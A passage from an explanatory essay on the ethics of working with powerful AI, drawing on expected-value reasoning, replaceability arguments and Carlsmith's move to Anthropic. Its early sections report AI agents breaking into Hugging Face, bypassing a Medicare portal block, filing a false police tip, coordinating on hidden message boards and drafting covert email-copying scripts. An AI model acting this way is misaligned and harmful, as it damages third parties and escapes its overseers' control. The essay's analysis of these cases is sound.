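# Is it permissible to collaborate with a powerful AI in hopes of doing good?

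## What does it mean to collaborate with a powerful AI?

To collaborate with a powerful AI is to knowingly contribute work, judgement or authority to what it does. The ethical question is whether a person may do this in the hope of benefiting society. A powerful AI is a system that can carry out long, consequential tasks with little supervision, so its errors or misuse could harm many people. The question resembles older ones in applied ethics about scientists who join weapons programmes or officials who stay in their posts under a government they distrust. It became practical when companies began to offer AI agents (programs that plan and take many steps on a computer by themselves) and large organisations, including banks, began to use them.

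"Collaboration" here means working together, not helping an occupying enemy. The word can also suggest a partner who shares one's aims, but we need not assume that an AI does. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, traces the habit of treating AI systems as advisers or collaborators to a feature he calls "experience-as-real". The output reads like a person's, so users respond as they would to a person, whether or not they think anyone is there. Someone can believe that an AI has no mind and still collaborate with it, because the moral question depends on what the person contributes and what happens to other people as a result.

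### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. One set of tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone and offline, but during training in May some had begun to leave messages for one another in shared software, and others had reached the internet. Engineers rebuilt the software in early July, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they gathered login details that people had left exposed online, entered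 Hugging Face's systems and searched for the answers to their tasks. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion.

No human directed any of this. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the exchange as an example of agents adopting each other's goals. The break-in was useless for cheating, because most of the agents already had the right answers from an easier shortcut, and the additional proof they were looking for would not have raised their scores.

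In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denies that the agent had "gone rogue" and says that somebody gave it a task and it cheated. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security failure, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it attributes the break-in to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. "Misaligned" usually describes an AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This is close to Woodward's account, since OpenAI does not allege malice either. Even on Woodward's reading, collaborators have reason to worry. If an AI will break into another company because someone gave it a hard problem, then the person who gives it problems contributes to the harm.

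A less dramatic case occurred on 18 June, outside any hacking test. An OpenAI agent was looking up figures on public medical spending in Australia when it was blocked from some of the information on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent got round the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government was more troubled by how long OpenAI took to report the incident. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complains that OpenAI gave no notice until 10 September.

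Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and no detective received it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It described the real-world impact of this and the other newly revealed incidents as minimal. Most of the behaviour in Anthropic's report falls under what the company calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task.

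Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 November. Two days earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI itself reported those incidents, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

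Incident counts are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks them, recorded 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But it counts reported incidents, and people were presumably looking harder after Hugging Face.

"Possibly dangerous" seems about right. Nobody died in any of these cases, and the worst happened under test conditions with safeguards reduced. But they show that current systems sometimes bypass explicit barriers to finish a job, even a dull one, and that the companies responsible can take weeks to find out.

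### Four kinds of collaboration

The lightest form of collaboration is use. A clerk who has an AI agent collect figures on drug prices contributes an instruction and perhaps a subscription fee, and controls at most that one task. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) call such relationships "layered" because the company that provides the AI shapes each exchange. The clerk is therefore also working, in a very small way, with the company.

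People who build or train an AI contribute to every later use of it. They have the most control before anyone knows what those uses will be, and in a large organisation that control is divided among many people. OpenAI found that a training run for the main model involved in the July break-in had reinforced complicated forms of cheating. It also found that an internal team had seen an agent on the message board, and some forbidden internet access, as early as late May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A conscientious engineer could easily have worked on that model without learning enough to object.

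Others advise on the AI's conduct. They judge what it should do or how it has behaved, and somebody else decides whether and how to act on their advice. After the break-in, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, and they produced 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), even though the first messages dated from May. If the company listens, advisers can direct the AI's later behaviour more closely than most engineers can. Their involvement also lends the company credibility, even if it ignores their advice.

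The human at the far end carries out the AI's plans or authorises them. Banks are already including this role in their procedures. One source in Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) says that banks now treat agents "more like employees", with defined permissions, and need to record which systems an agent entered, what it did there and whether a person approved. Such a record can later show whose decision it was.

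The moral question becomes more pressing along this scale because more of the outcome depends on one person's decision. If the clerk refuses to use the system, almost nothing changes, and any harm the system does depends on many other choices. If the person who authorises a plan refuses, the plan stops, at least until someone replaces them. They have usually seen the plan, too, so they can't claim to have been ignorant or helpless. The scale is rough. A chief engineer may contribute far more than an outside adviser, and an official who approves hundreds of plans a day without reading them has control in name only. Small contributors may still be complicit, that is, share responsibility for a wrong whose main author is someone else. More control is not always better, either. If nobody can check or remove the person who decides, that person has sole control, which has its own dangers.

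What a person in one of these positions ought to do also depends on their role towards the AI. Earp and colleagues start with human relationships, which they say can serve four functions: care, where people give according to need; transaction, where they keep track of what each owes; hierarchy, where one has authority over the other; and mating. People expect different mixtures of these functions in different relationships. A boss may give an employee orders, for example, but not the reverse. In a US sample, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements of behaviour better than kinship, closeness or interdependence did. But Earp and colleagues say explicitly that their model leaves open whether the expectations are correct.

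Hierarchy is the function that matters most for someone who authorises an AI's plans. The human is formally the boss, but if the AI drafts every plan and the human lacks the time or knowledge to question it, the two have in effect swapped roles. A manager of people can rely a little on a subordinate's conscience and expect some objection to a shameful order, but Earp and colleagues argue that present AI systems can only simulate the recognition of duties. If so, whatever conscience the partnership has must come from its human members and from the company and institutions around them.

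### The health adviser case

A government asks an economist to be the main human partner of a powerful AI that will redesign the country's health system. The plan is expected to prevent 2,000 deaths a year for ten years. In tests, the AI has acted outside its instructions. If the economist declines, a less cautious candidate is ready to take the post.

The health adviser case, as this report will call it, is invented, but none of its features is far-fetched after 2026. The economist would be at or near the authorising end of the scale, so she cannot treat her part as one request among millions. The warning about the AI is real but unspecific, while the expected benefit is large and her refusal would not obviously make anyone safer.

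### Forbidden, permissible, required and admirable acts

An act is permissible if it is not morally forbidden, and required if not doing it is forbidden. Keeping a solemn promise is normally required, while taking up the violin is merely permissible. Some permissible acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, are admirable but go beyond duty. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory.

If taking the post is forbidden, the good the economist hopes to do there cannot make it acceptable. If refusing is forbidden, she has to take it, even if she has misgivings. If neither is forbidden, she is free to choose, and a friend who would have chosen otherwise has no grounds to accuse her of wrongdoing. A person may therefore think collaboration is permissible but unwise, or decline it with a clear conscience. Some philosophers also believe in true moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong.

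A role can turn a generous act into a duty. Earp and colleagues give the example of staying home to look after someone, which people praise in a friend but expect of a parent. Similarly, a citizen who spent her evenings checking the AI's proposals for errors would be doing something generous, but the same checking is the economist's job once she holds the post.

### Three families of moral theory

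Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong according to how good its outcomes are, compared with those of the alternatives. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who measured outcomes by the happiness of everyone affected. Since nobody knows the outcomes in advance, consequentialists usually weigh each possible result by its probability. In the economist's case, a consequentialist would compare how the health system would fare under her with how it would fare under the other candidate. In its strict form, the view says she must take the post if doing so has the best expected result, and otherwise must refuse. She has a free choice only if the two options tie. Some consequentialists find this too demanding and hold that an outcome need only be good enough.

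Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, because they breach a duty or violate a right. The classic source is Immanuel Kant, who demanded that people never treat others merely as means. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor to save five patients with the organs. Most deontologists think that people may, and sometimes must, do good within the limits that duties set, and some think a duty can be overridden when the stakes are extreme enough. In the economist's case, they would look at what the plan does to particular people, and at what she has promised and to whom. They still have difficulty explaining why it should be wrong to breach a duty once when that would prevent several breaches of the same kind.

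Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, explains right action in terms of what a person of good character would do. Such a person has virtues such as courage and honesty, and also practical wisdom, the trained judgement needed to tell courage from rashness in a given situation. Motive and manner matter more here than in the other two families. Two economists could sign the same contract and run the same programme, one out of concern for patients and the other for the pleasure of being indispensable, and a virtue ethicist would see a moral difference between them even if the death rate were the same. The usual objection is that the theory offers too little guidance when people most need it, because people of good character may disagree about whether to take the job.

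## Can the expected good outweigh the risk?

Consequentialists list the possible outcomes of collaborating, give each a probability and a value, multiply the two and add up the results. Economists call this total the expected value. Consequentialists then do the same for the alternatives, including declining, and choose the option with the highest total. Because expected value is an average over everything that might happen, a choice can have an excellent expected value and still end in disaster.

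### The economist's sum

In the health adviser case, the plan should prevent 2,000 deaths a year for ten years, or 20,000 in all. We can treat this as the average of every result short of catastrophe, from a triumph to an expensive disappointment. Suppose that a catastrophic failure, such as a collapse of hospital supplies that nobody notices in time, would cost 1,000,000 lives. Suppose also, to begin with, that the project goes ahead only if the economist joins. Declining is then worth zero, and joining is worth

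20,000 − (p × 1,000,000) lives,

where p is the probability of catastrophe that the project adds to the risks the country already runs. The break-even value of p is 20,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 2%.

| Added probability of catastrophe | Expected lives lost | Expected net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19,000 saved |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 saved |
| 2% | 20,000 | 0 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 10,000 lost |
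| 5% | 50,000 | 30,000 lost |

At a 3% risk of catastrophe, the economist should refuse, even though the project would be very likely to avoid one. The break-even risk depends heavily on the assumptions. If the plan saves only half as many lives as the government hopes, the break-even risk falls to 1%. If the worst failure were the death of all eight billion people alive, it would be about one in 400,000. And if the less cautious candidate would run the same plan anyway, the 20,000 lives would be saved either way, so the only question is who would run it more safely.

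### Where the numbers come from

A 2% risk over ten years is about 0.2% a year, and nobody can measure that in advance for a system of this kind. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 2%, the government would have to watch about 150 independent projects like this one run for ten years without a catastrophe. The economist has some test reports in which the AI acted outside its instructions, and she has to use her judgement to estimate the risk from them.

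She should use the probability-weighted average of her risk estimates, not her best guess. Suppose she thinks the risk is probably 1%, but sees a 10% chance that she has badly misunderstood the system and the risk is really 20%. The average is then 2.9%, and the project loses 9,000 lives in expectation. Most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that she is wrong about the AI, which is also the part she knows least about.

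Published estimates are not much more reliable. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate was actually 25%. Hazem does not know where the lower figure came from and suspects that he failed to check it while using Claude to find sources. If the economist had underestimated the risk by the same factor, the result would change from 12,500 lives saved to 230,000 lost.

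Another common error is to estimate one person's impact by dividing a group's achievement by its number of members. A reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objects that 500 safety researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, so a newcomer adds less than the average member. This still assumes that the newcomer helps. In a reply to *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, the writer advises people not to start such a career until they can explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid doing more of it, and considers this more important than adjusting the inputs of a model. That seems right, because mistaking harm for help reverses the decision, whereas misjudging the size of the effect may not change it.

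Nobody can learn from a catastrophe and try again, as they can with ordinary losses, which makes delay valuable. Comparing only joining now with declining leaves out this option. Suppose a project would save 2,000 lives a year for ten years but carries a 3% risk of killing a million people. Starting now would save 20,000 lives against 30,000 expected deaths, a net loss of 10,000. If a year of testing would cut the risk to 1%, the project would save 18,000 lives over the remaining nine years against 10,000 expected deaths, a net gain of 8,000.

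If ten honest candidates each estimate the risk and the true figure is 3%, some will guess too high and some too low, but only those who guess below 2% will want the post. The government will therefore tend to hire someone who underestimates the danger, even if none of the candidates is vain or greedy. Wanting the job makes this bias worse. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ben Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, remarks how convenient it is to conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well.

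### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years. He was to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important role in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone alive. He also says nobody has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The most promising plan he knows of relies on good luck or on getting weaker AIs to solve the problem in time.

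He also denies that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger. He thinks the only viable defence of building it is that someone else might do so anyway. This makes it hard to cite him in support of the economist, since lives saved by better health care are the sort of benefit he finds insufficient. Her AI, though, is presumably much less powerful than the one he fears.

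Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A company at the front of the field can set standards for others, publish safety research on the most advanced models, show the public how those models misbehave, and argue credibly for regulation. He thinks these opportunities outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusts any hopeful story in which the company does the right thing even though it cripples its business.

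He might take the job even if he thought Anthropic harmful overall. To a first approximation, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so working for a harmful one does harm. But the employee's own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm. He says he knows safety-minded people at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic whose work seems to do this.

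In the health case, suppose the project is going ahead at a 3% risk, with an expected net loss of 10,000 lives. A safety officer whose work cuts the risk to 2.5% saves 5,000 lives in expectation, though the project still has an expected net loss of 5,000. Now suppose her reputation also reassures the minister, who gives the AI wider powers, which adds 0.6 percentage points of risk. The total is then 3.1%, slightly higher than it would have been without her. Both effects are easy to imagine but hard to measure, so the argument that a person can do good inside a harmful institution is sound but doesn't show that any particular person is doing so.

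Carlsmith concedes that joining might breach a duty, and so be impermissible, even if the expected result is good. He has a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers at AI companies are acting rightly in this respect too, but he does not try to prove it.

A more specific objection to Carlsmith's own task is that most of the danger of an AI takeover may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would achieve little. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but answers that an obedient system can also do catastrophic damage if its instructions are flawed, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and that there is a large grey area between obeying a document and flouting it. The content of the instructions also affects other dangers, such as misuse by people who want power.

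He knowingly accepts some of the downsides. Anthropic already employs many of the people who worry most about AI, and he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to their number. He negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval on anything except his work there. He intends to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave, and says he would leave if he decided that joining was a mistake or could no longer write publicly as he wished. But he thinks the most likely reason he would leave is to do more useful work elsewhere.

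### The replies

Greg Colbourn, commenting on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the piece "incredible". He writes that it reads as a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, and accuses Carlsmith of tying himself in knots to defend what he knows to be wrong. Richard Chappell replies that Carlsmith simply weighs the objections and reaches a different answer from Colbourn. Chappell is inclined to agree with Carlsmith.

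Chappell is right that there is no contradiction. The double-digit figure is the risk from the whole technology, while Carlsmith's choice depends on how much he personally would raise or lower it. Someone can think a ship has a 20% chance of sinking and still board it to work the pumps. If Carlsmith lowered the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, he would save an expected 800,000 of the people now alive. If he raised it by the same amount, he would do as much harm, and a very small difference could determine which he does.

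Colbourn's other objection is better: Carlsmith ignores the option of working against companies like Anthropic, for instance as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss efforts to restrain AI development, and argues that people inside the companies can promote them too. But he explicitly declines to explain how he compared the job with his own other options. For a consequentialist, the choice depends on that comparison, so readers can follow his reasoning about Anthropic but can't check whether he should have gone there.

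Carlsmith says Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and Michael Dickens asks what conditions would make that the right move. Michaël Trazzi wonders whether investors would replace Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, if he tried to withdraw. According to an automated critique posted by David Reinstein, Carlsmith's essay says too little about how many worried researchers might rationalise their way to the same conclusion. Another reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose products he might have to call unsafe. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest but planned to accept the shares for now, partly so he could donate and partly for himself and his family.

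### The advice from 80,000 Hours

Carlsmith's case is unusual. For most people considering such a job, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) offers more general advice about "frontier" companies, which build the most capable models. The organisation revised the advice substantially in August 2024, and Koehler (2024) explains in a forum post of the same title that the previous year's events had increased its concern about these jobs. As of September 2026, it had made no further substantial update.

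80,000 Hours's verdict on working at these AI companies is "it's complicated". A job at one may be the most useful some people could have, but some of the jobs may be extremely harmful. 80,000 Hours favours work aimed at particular dangers, such as safety research, rules for releasing new models, and security against model theft. Like Carlsmith, it thinks such work can reduce risk even at a company that increases risk overall. Most other jobs, from building larger models to marketing and sales, mainly help the company succeed and bring dangerous systems closer. It advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It also thinks it is a weak argument that someone else would do the work anyway.

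80,000 Hours admits that the categories overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. The method made models easier to control but also more useful, so it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this kind of research still reduces risk on balance, but reports sharp disagreement about which research does. It also says that faster progress isn't always harmful, because if companies slow down now while the world keeps building computer chips, they may later be able to advance very suddenly, leaving everyone less time to adapt.

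Some of the advice is out of date. In 2024 it seemed reasonable to say that training a model further after the main run hastened powerful AI less than making the model bigger did. Companies have since obtained some of their largest gains from that further training, so an engineer who relied on the distinction could easily underestimate the effect of her work.

A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare influence which may soon disappear, and urges them to use it. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the influential *AI 2027* report. Leung and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI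 by then, so their examples are better evidence for the value of having worked there than for the value of staying.

Todd, speaking for himself in 2026, also calls the matter complicated. He attributes much of the disagreement to how likely people think catastrophe is. Those who consider it almost certain, and safety research hopeless, want an indefinite pause and see working at AI companies as useless or harmful. Those who expect humanity to survive, and want to improve the odds, are much more in favor of such work. He would like anyone who joins to have a concrete strategy, friends who will challenge them, and a written commitment about what they will do if certain things happen.

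Critics say that 80,000 Hours has itself done harm. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a forum discussion of its video channel, one critic argues that it gave the most ethically motivated people a "green light" to work at AI companies, when they might otherwise have accepted academic salaries. On this account, universities lost the people who could have criticised the companies independently and advised governments. An employee weighing the good she could do against the risk is unlikely to count that loss, because it falls on an institution she never joined.

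### The case for never joining

Some people advise every engineer who asks not to take these jobs. They argue that the companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that each advance brings humanity closer to extinction because no company is on course to control a system more intelligent than its makers. They think safety staff contribute to the danger too, because their work makes the next model easier to sell or makes building it look acceptable. An employee who hopes to blow the whistle may lack access to the important facts and will probably get only one chance. One who hopes to steer the company has to gain influence and then resist its commercial interests, and most earlier employees who tried this ended up leaving.

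Remmelt (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even pure safety work at the leading companies does harm in expectation. He says safety researchers cannot catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that methods for inspecting and controlling models help turn them into products, and that even a study of a dangerous ability may give a colleague the idea of building it.

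If this argument is right, Carlsmith is wrong to expect his work to do more good than harm, and his talent only increases the harm. But the argument needs two premises that its defenders have not established: that research inside the companies has almost no chance of making advanced AI safe, and that an extra safety researcher speeds up development by more than a trivial amount. Someone who thinks the companies have even a modest chance of making AI safe could reasonably accept slightly faster development to improve that chance. Todd would also find it frightening if nobody who worried about safety worked at any of the top companies, and it is hard to see how their absence would help. Even if outsiders discovered how to make AI safe, someone inside the companies would still have to apply the discovery.

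The permissive view has its own weakness, because an insider's access may not give her influence. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that an insider has a shorter path to influence because her manager's job is to persuade the right people that her work matters, though it warns that this may not always happen. It did not happen at OpenAI in 2026. The leaders who dealt with the July outage had not grasped what an internal team saw in May, so a worried employee on that team would have had little effect despite her excellent access.

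On the evidence, it would go too far to rule out all such work or to encourage it in general. A job whose main purpose is to reduce a specific danger, at a company that acts on what its staff find, can plausibly have a good expected value. A job that mainly makes the AI more powerful or more widely used needs a much better argument, and the economist's job is closer to this kind. She would not be building the model, but a successful national health plan would promote it and make other governments want a similar plan. She also can't tell whether the added risk is 1% or 3%. She should ask the government for the year of testing before she relies on an expected-value calculation to accept or refuse.

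## Does it matter that someone else would do the work anyway?

Suppose the government refuses to wait a year for tests. The economist thinks the project carries a 3% risk of catastrophe, so she expects it to cause 10,000 more deaths than it prevents, and she would rather decline. But the less cautious candidate can start on Monday. If the project will go ahead without her, she may wonder what her refusal would achieve.

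Her doubt is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she refused. If she is fully replaceable, the outcome is the same whether she accepts or refuses. Anyone who judges acts only by the difference they make must then conclude that accepting does no harm.

### Glover's weapons scientist

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. A hired killer or a gas chamber overseer could offer the same excuse, since somebody will always take those jobs, and few of us would accept it from them. In milder cases people may give it some weight. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) proposes a model of everyday judgement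 which predicts that we hold people more responsible the harder they would have been to replace.

Glover thinks we can't refute the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Described fully, the scientist's act is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, the result would be no worse. If we leave the other people out of the description, the test can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a state in a nuclear standoff would conclude that it should disarm because it would be good if every state did, but it might be destroyed if it disarmed alone.

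Glover is more hopeful that the side effects provide an answer. If the scientist refuses the job, he could do useful research elsewhere, which the other applicants might not look for. His refusal on principle could make the work a little less respectable among his colleagues, whereas applicants who were turned down would probably only complain about the shortage of posts. He could also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked as slowly as he dared, he would have to lie constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

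Sometimes the side effects are too small to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by taking the job, and Glover thinks we should then accept the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. Refusing just to keep one's hands clean would leave other people worse off. Glover ends the essay by adding that it may be better not to publicise such conclusions.

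### The economist and her rival

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2014) applies the same reasoning to jobs that do good. In its example, a charity worker called Sophie saves ten lives a week. If whoever would have had the job instead would save nine, Sophie's choice to work there saves one extra life a week.

In the health adviser case, suppose the rival would save 15,000 lives at a 4% risk of the catastrophe that kills a million people. The expected results are:

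Economist: 20,000 − (0.03 × 1,000,000) = −10,000 lives

Rival: 15,000 − (0.04 × 1,000,000) = −25,000 lives

Her taking the post is 15,000 lives better than leaving it to him, but the project does harm either way, and cancelling it would be better still. Two-thirds of her advantage comes from a one-percentage-point difference in risk that nobody can measure, and job candidates rarely think their rivals are more careful than they are.

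The post might also stay empty. Let q be the probability that the rival fills it if she declines. Declining then has an expected result of −25,000q, and taking the post is better only if

−10,000 > −25,000q, so q > 10,000 / 25,000 = 40%.

| Chance that the rival fills the post | Expected result if she declines | Taking the post is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 lives worse |
| 20% | 5,000 lost | 5,000 lives worse |
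| 40% | 10,000 lost | equally good |
| 60% | 15,000 lost | 5,000 lives better |
| 100% | 25,000 lost | 15,000 lives better |

If she has misjudged the rival and his risk would also be 3%, the expected loss under him is only 15,000 lives and the break-even chance rises to 67%. If he would do the job as well as she would, her taking it is never better than her declining.

A government with a long list of candidates can usually fill a post. Suppose there are ten others, all as careless as the rival, and each has an independent 20% chance of accepting. The chance that at least one accepts is 89%. But if the economist refused publicly and her reasons cut each candidate's chance to 5%, the figure would fall to 40%, the break-even point. So the effect on colleagues that Glover mentions could determine whether someone should take the post, at least if her colleagues listen to her.

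MacAskill mainly defends taking a high-paying job to give away the money. He argues that even an engineer at a petrochemical company may make nobody worse off if someone with fewer scruples would otherwise have the job. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

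But MacAskill refuses to defend "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men and concentration camp guards. He says a morally sensitive person could hardly go through with such work, and there are strong objections to it besides its consequences. He also grants that George, a chemist in a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, may have reason to refuse a weapons job that violates his deepest commitments. Since a camp guard is as replaceable as a petrochemical engineer, replaceability can't explain why one job is acceptable and the other isn't. So we have to decide whether the economist's job is reprehensible before we can use replaceability to defend it.

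### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agrees that we should usually look at the difference an act makes. If four people can save a hundred trapped miners without your help, you should save ten people elsewhere instead of joining them for a share of the credit. But suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither does wrong. Parfit answers that an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

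The economist and her rival do not form such a set, because X and Y both fired, whereas the rival never does anything if the economist takes the post. For Parfit, the group that does the harm is the smallest group of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. He imagines that X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully. Before it takes effect, Y does something that saves another person's life but unavoidably kills the man painlessly. X could have prevented the death alone, so X is the whole group, and Y did what he should have done.

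The government could have cancelled the health project alone, so on Parfit's definition it seems to be the whole group, and the economist is outside it, like Y. This may be too lenient. If a dictator could call off an execution and a second executioner is waiting outside, then by the same reasoning the first executioner isn't guilty. Anyone who thinks he is guilty needs an objection that doesn't depend on whether his act changes the outcome.

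Parfit also says that choosing the best act available to you is not always enough. He thinks you should ask whether you belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and persuade the group to do so if you can. The economist could propose to her rival that they both refuse until the government agrees to a year of testing. On the earlier figures, the project would then save an expected 8,000 lives. That is 18,000 better than if she took the post now, and a larger gain than she makes by taking the post to keep her rival out.

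### How replaceable are skilled workers?

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, 80,000 Hours (2015) withdrew some of its earlier advice. It recommends asking an employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and points out that someone who suits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. So the economist can consistently say that the work will happen anyway and that she would do it much better only if she means that somebody will certainly hold the post and that it matters a lot who it is. She then can't deny responsibility for how she does the job.

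In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argue about whether it is ethical to work at companies that make AI more capable. They drew their sides at random, so neither necessarily believes what he says, and they spent under two hours looking for the strongest arguments. Ben, who has to defend taking the jobs, mostly defends people who would do something their replacements wouldn't, so their case doesn't rest on the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. One might have a concrete plan for preventing disaster, and Ben argues that even a 10% chance of success would be enough. Another might resign in protest, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, or use a senior position to tell the public that the company's technology could kill them.

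Ben is less comfortable with people who join just so that somebody decent has power. He imagines that half of all Nazis had privately opposed Nazism and stayed to provide some opposition from within, in which case they would have been doing half the Nazis' work. He suggests that an organisation's opponents should together supply less than 5% of its resources. This is hard to arrange, since each new recruit sees only her own decision.

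Lawrence answers that high pay and prestige already attract too many people to AI companies, so one more probably does harm. Of the thousands who have joined citing safety, he thinks perhaps fewer than ten fit any of Ben's descriptions. He also says that METR, the research group that later analysed OpenAI's runaway agents, struggles to hire, largely because other employers pay more. If so, a researcher who chooses an AI company over METR may take a job that many others wanted, while the METR job stays unfilled.

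Ben doubts that most people have such a choice. He guesses that the companies employ about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and that independent organisations could not absorb them. He thinks most would "go home", meaning take a well-paid job at another technology or trading company. Lawrence mainly meets the most promising employees, so he concedes that this may be true of the average one. By the end they agree that joining can be right in principle and that few people are in that position. They still disagree about whether an employee could bind herself in advance. Ben proposes a private board of three people who could make her quit by a majority vote, but Lawrence doubts that people would sign up or that a company would hire them if they did.

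What the rejected candidate does instead also matters. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement because each replacement leaves a gap that someone else may fill, and so on down a chain. Suppose the economist's rival takes a similar post in a neighbouring country's health ministry, one that would otherwise have stayed empty, and does the same damage there. If she accepts her post, the expected loss is 10,000 lives at home and 25,000 abroad. If she declines, it is 25,000 in total.

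### Companies and states in a race

Each AI company also argues that if it stopped, a less careful competitor would build the same systems, and governments argue the same about rival states. Carlsmith considers this argument the only viable defence of building superintelligence at present.

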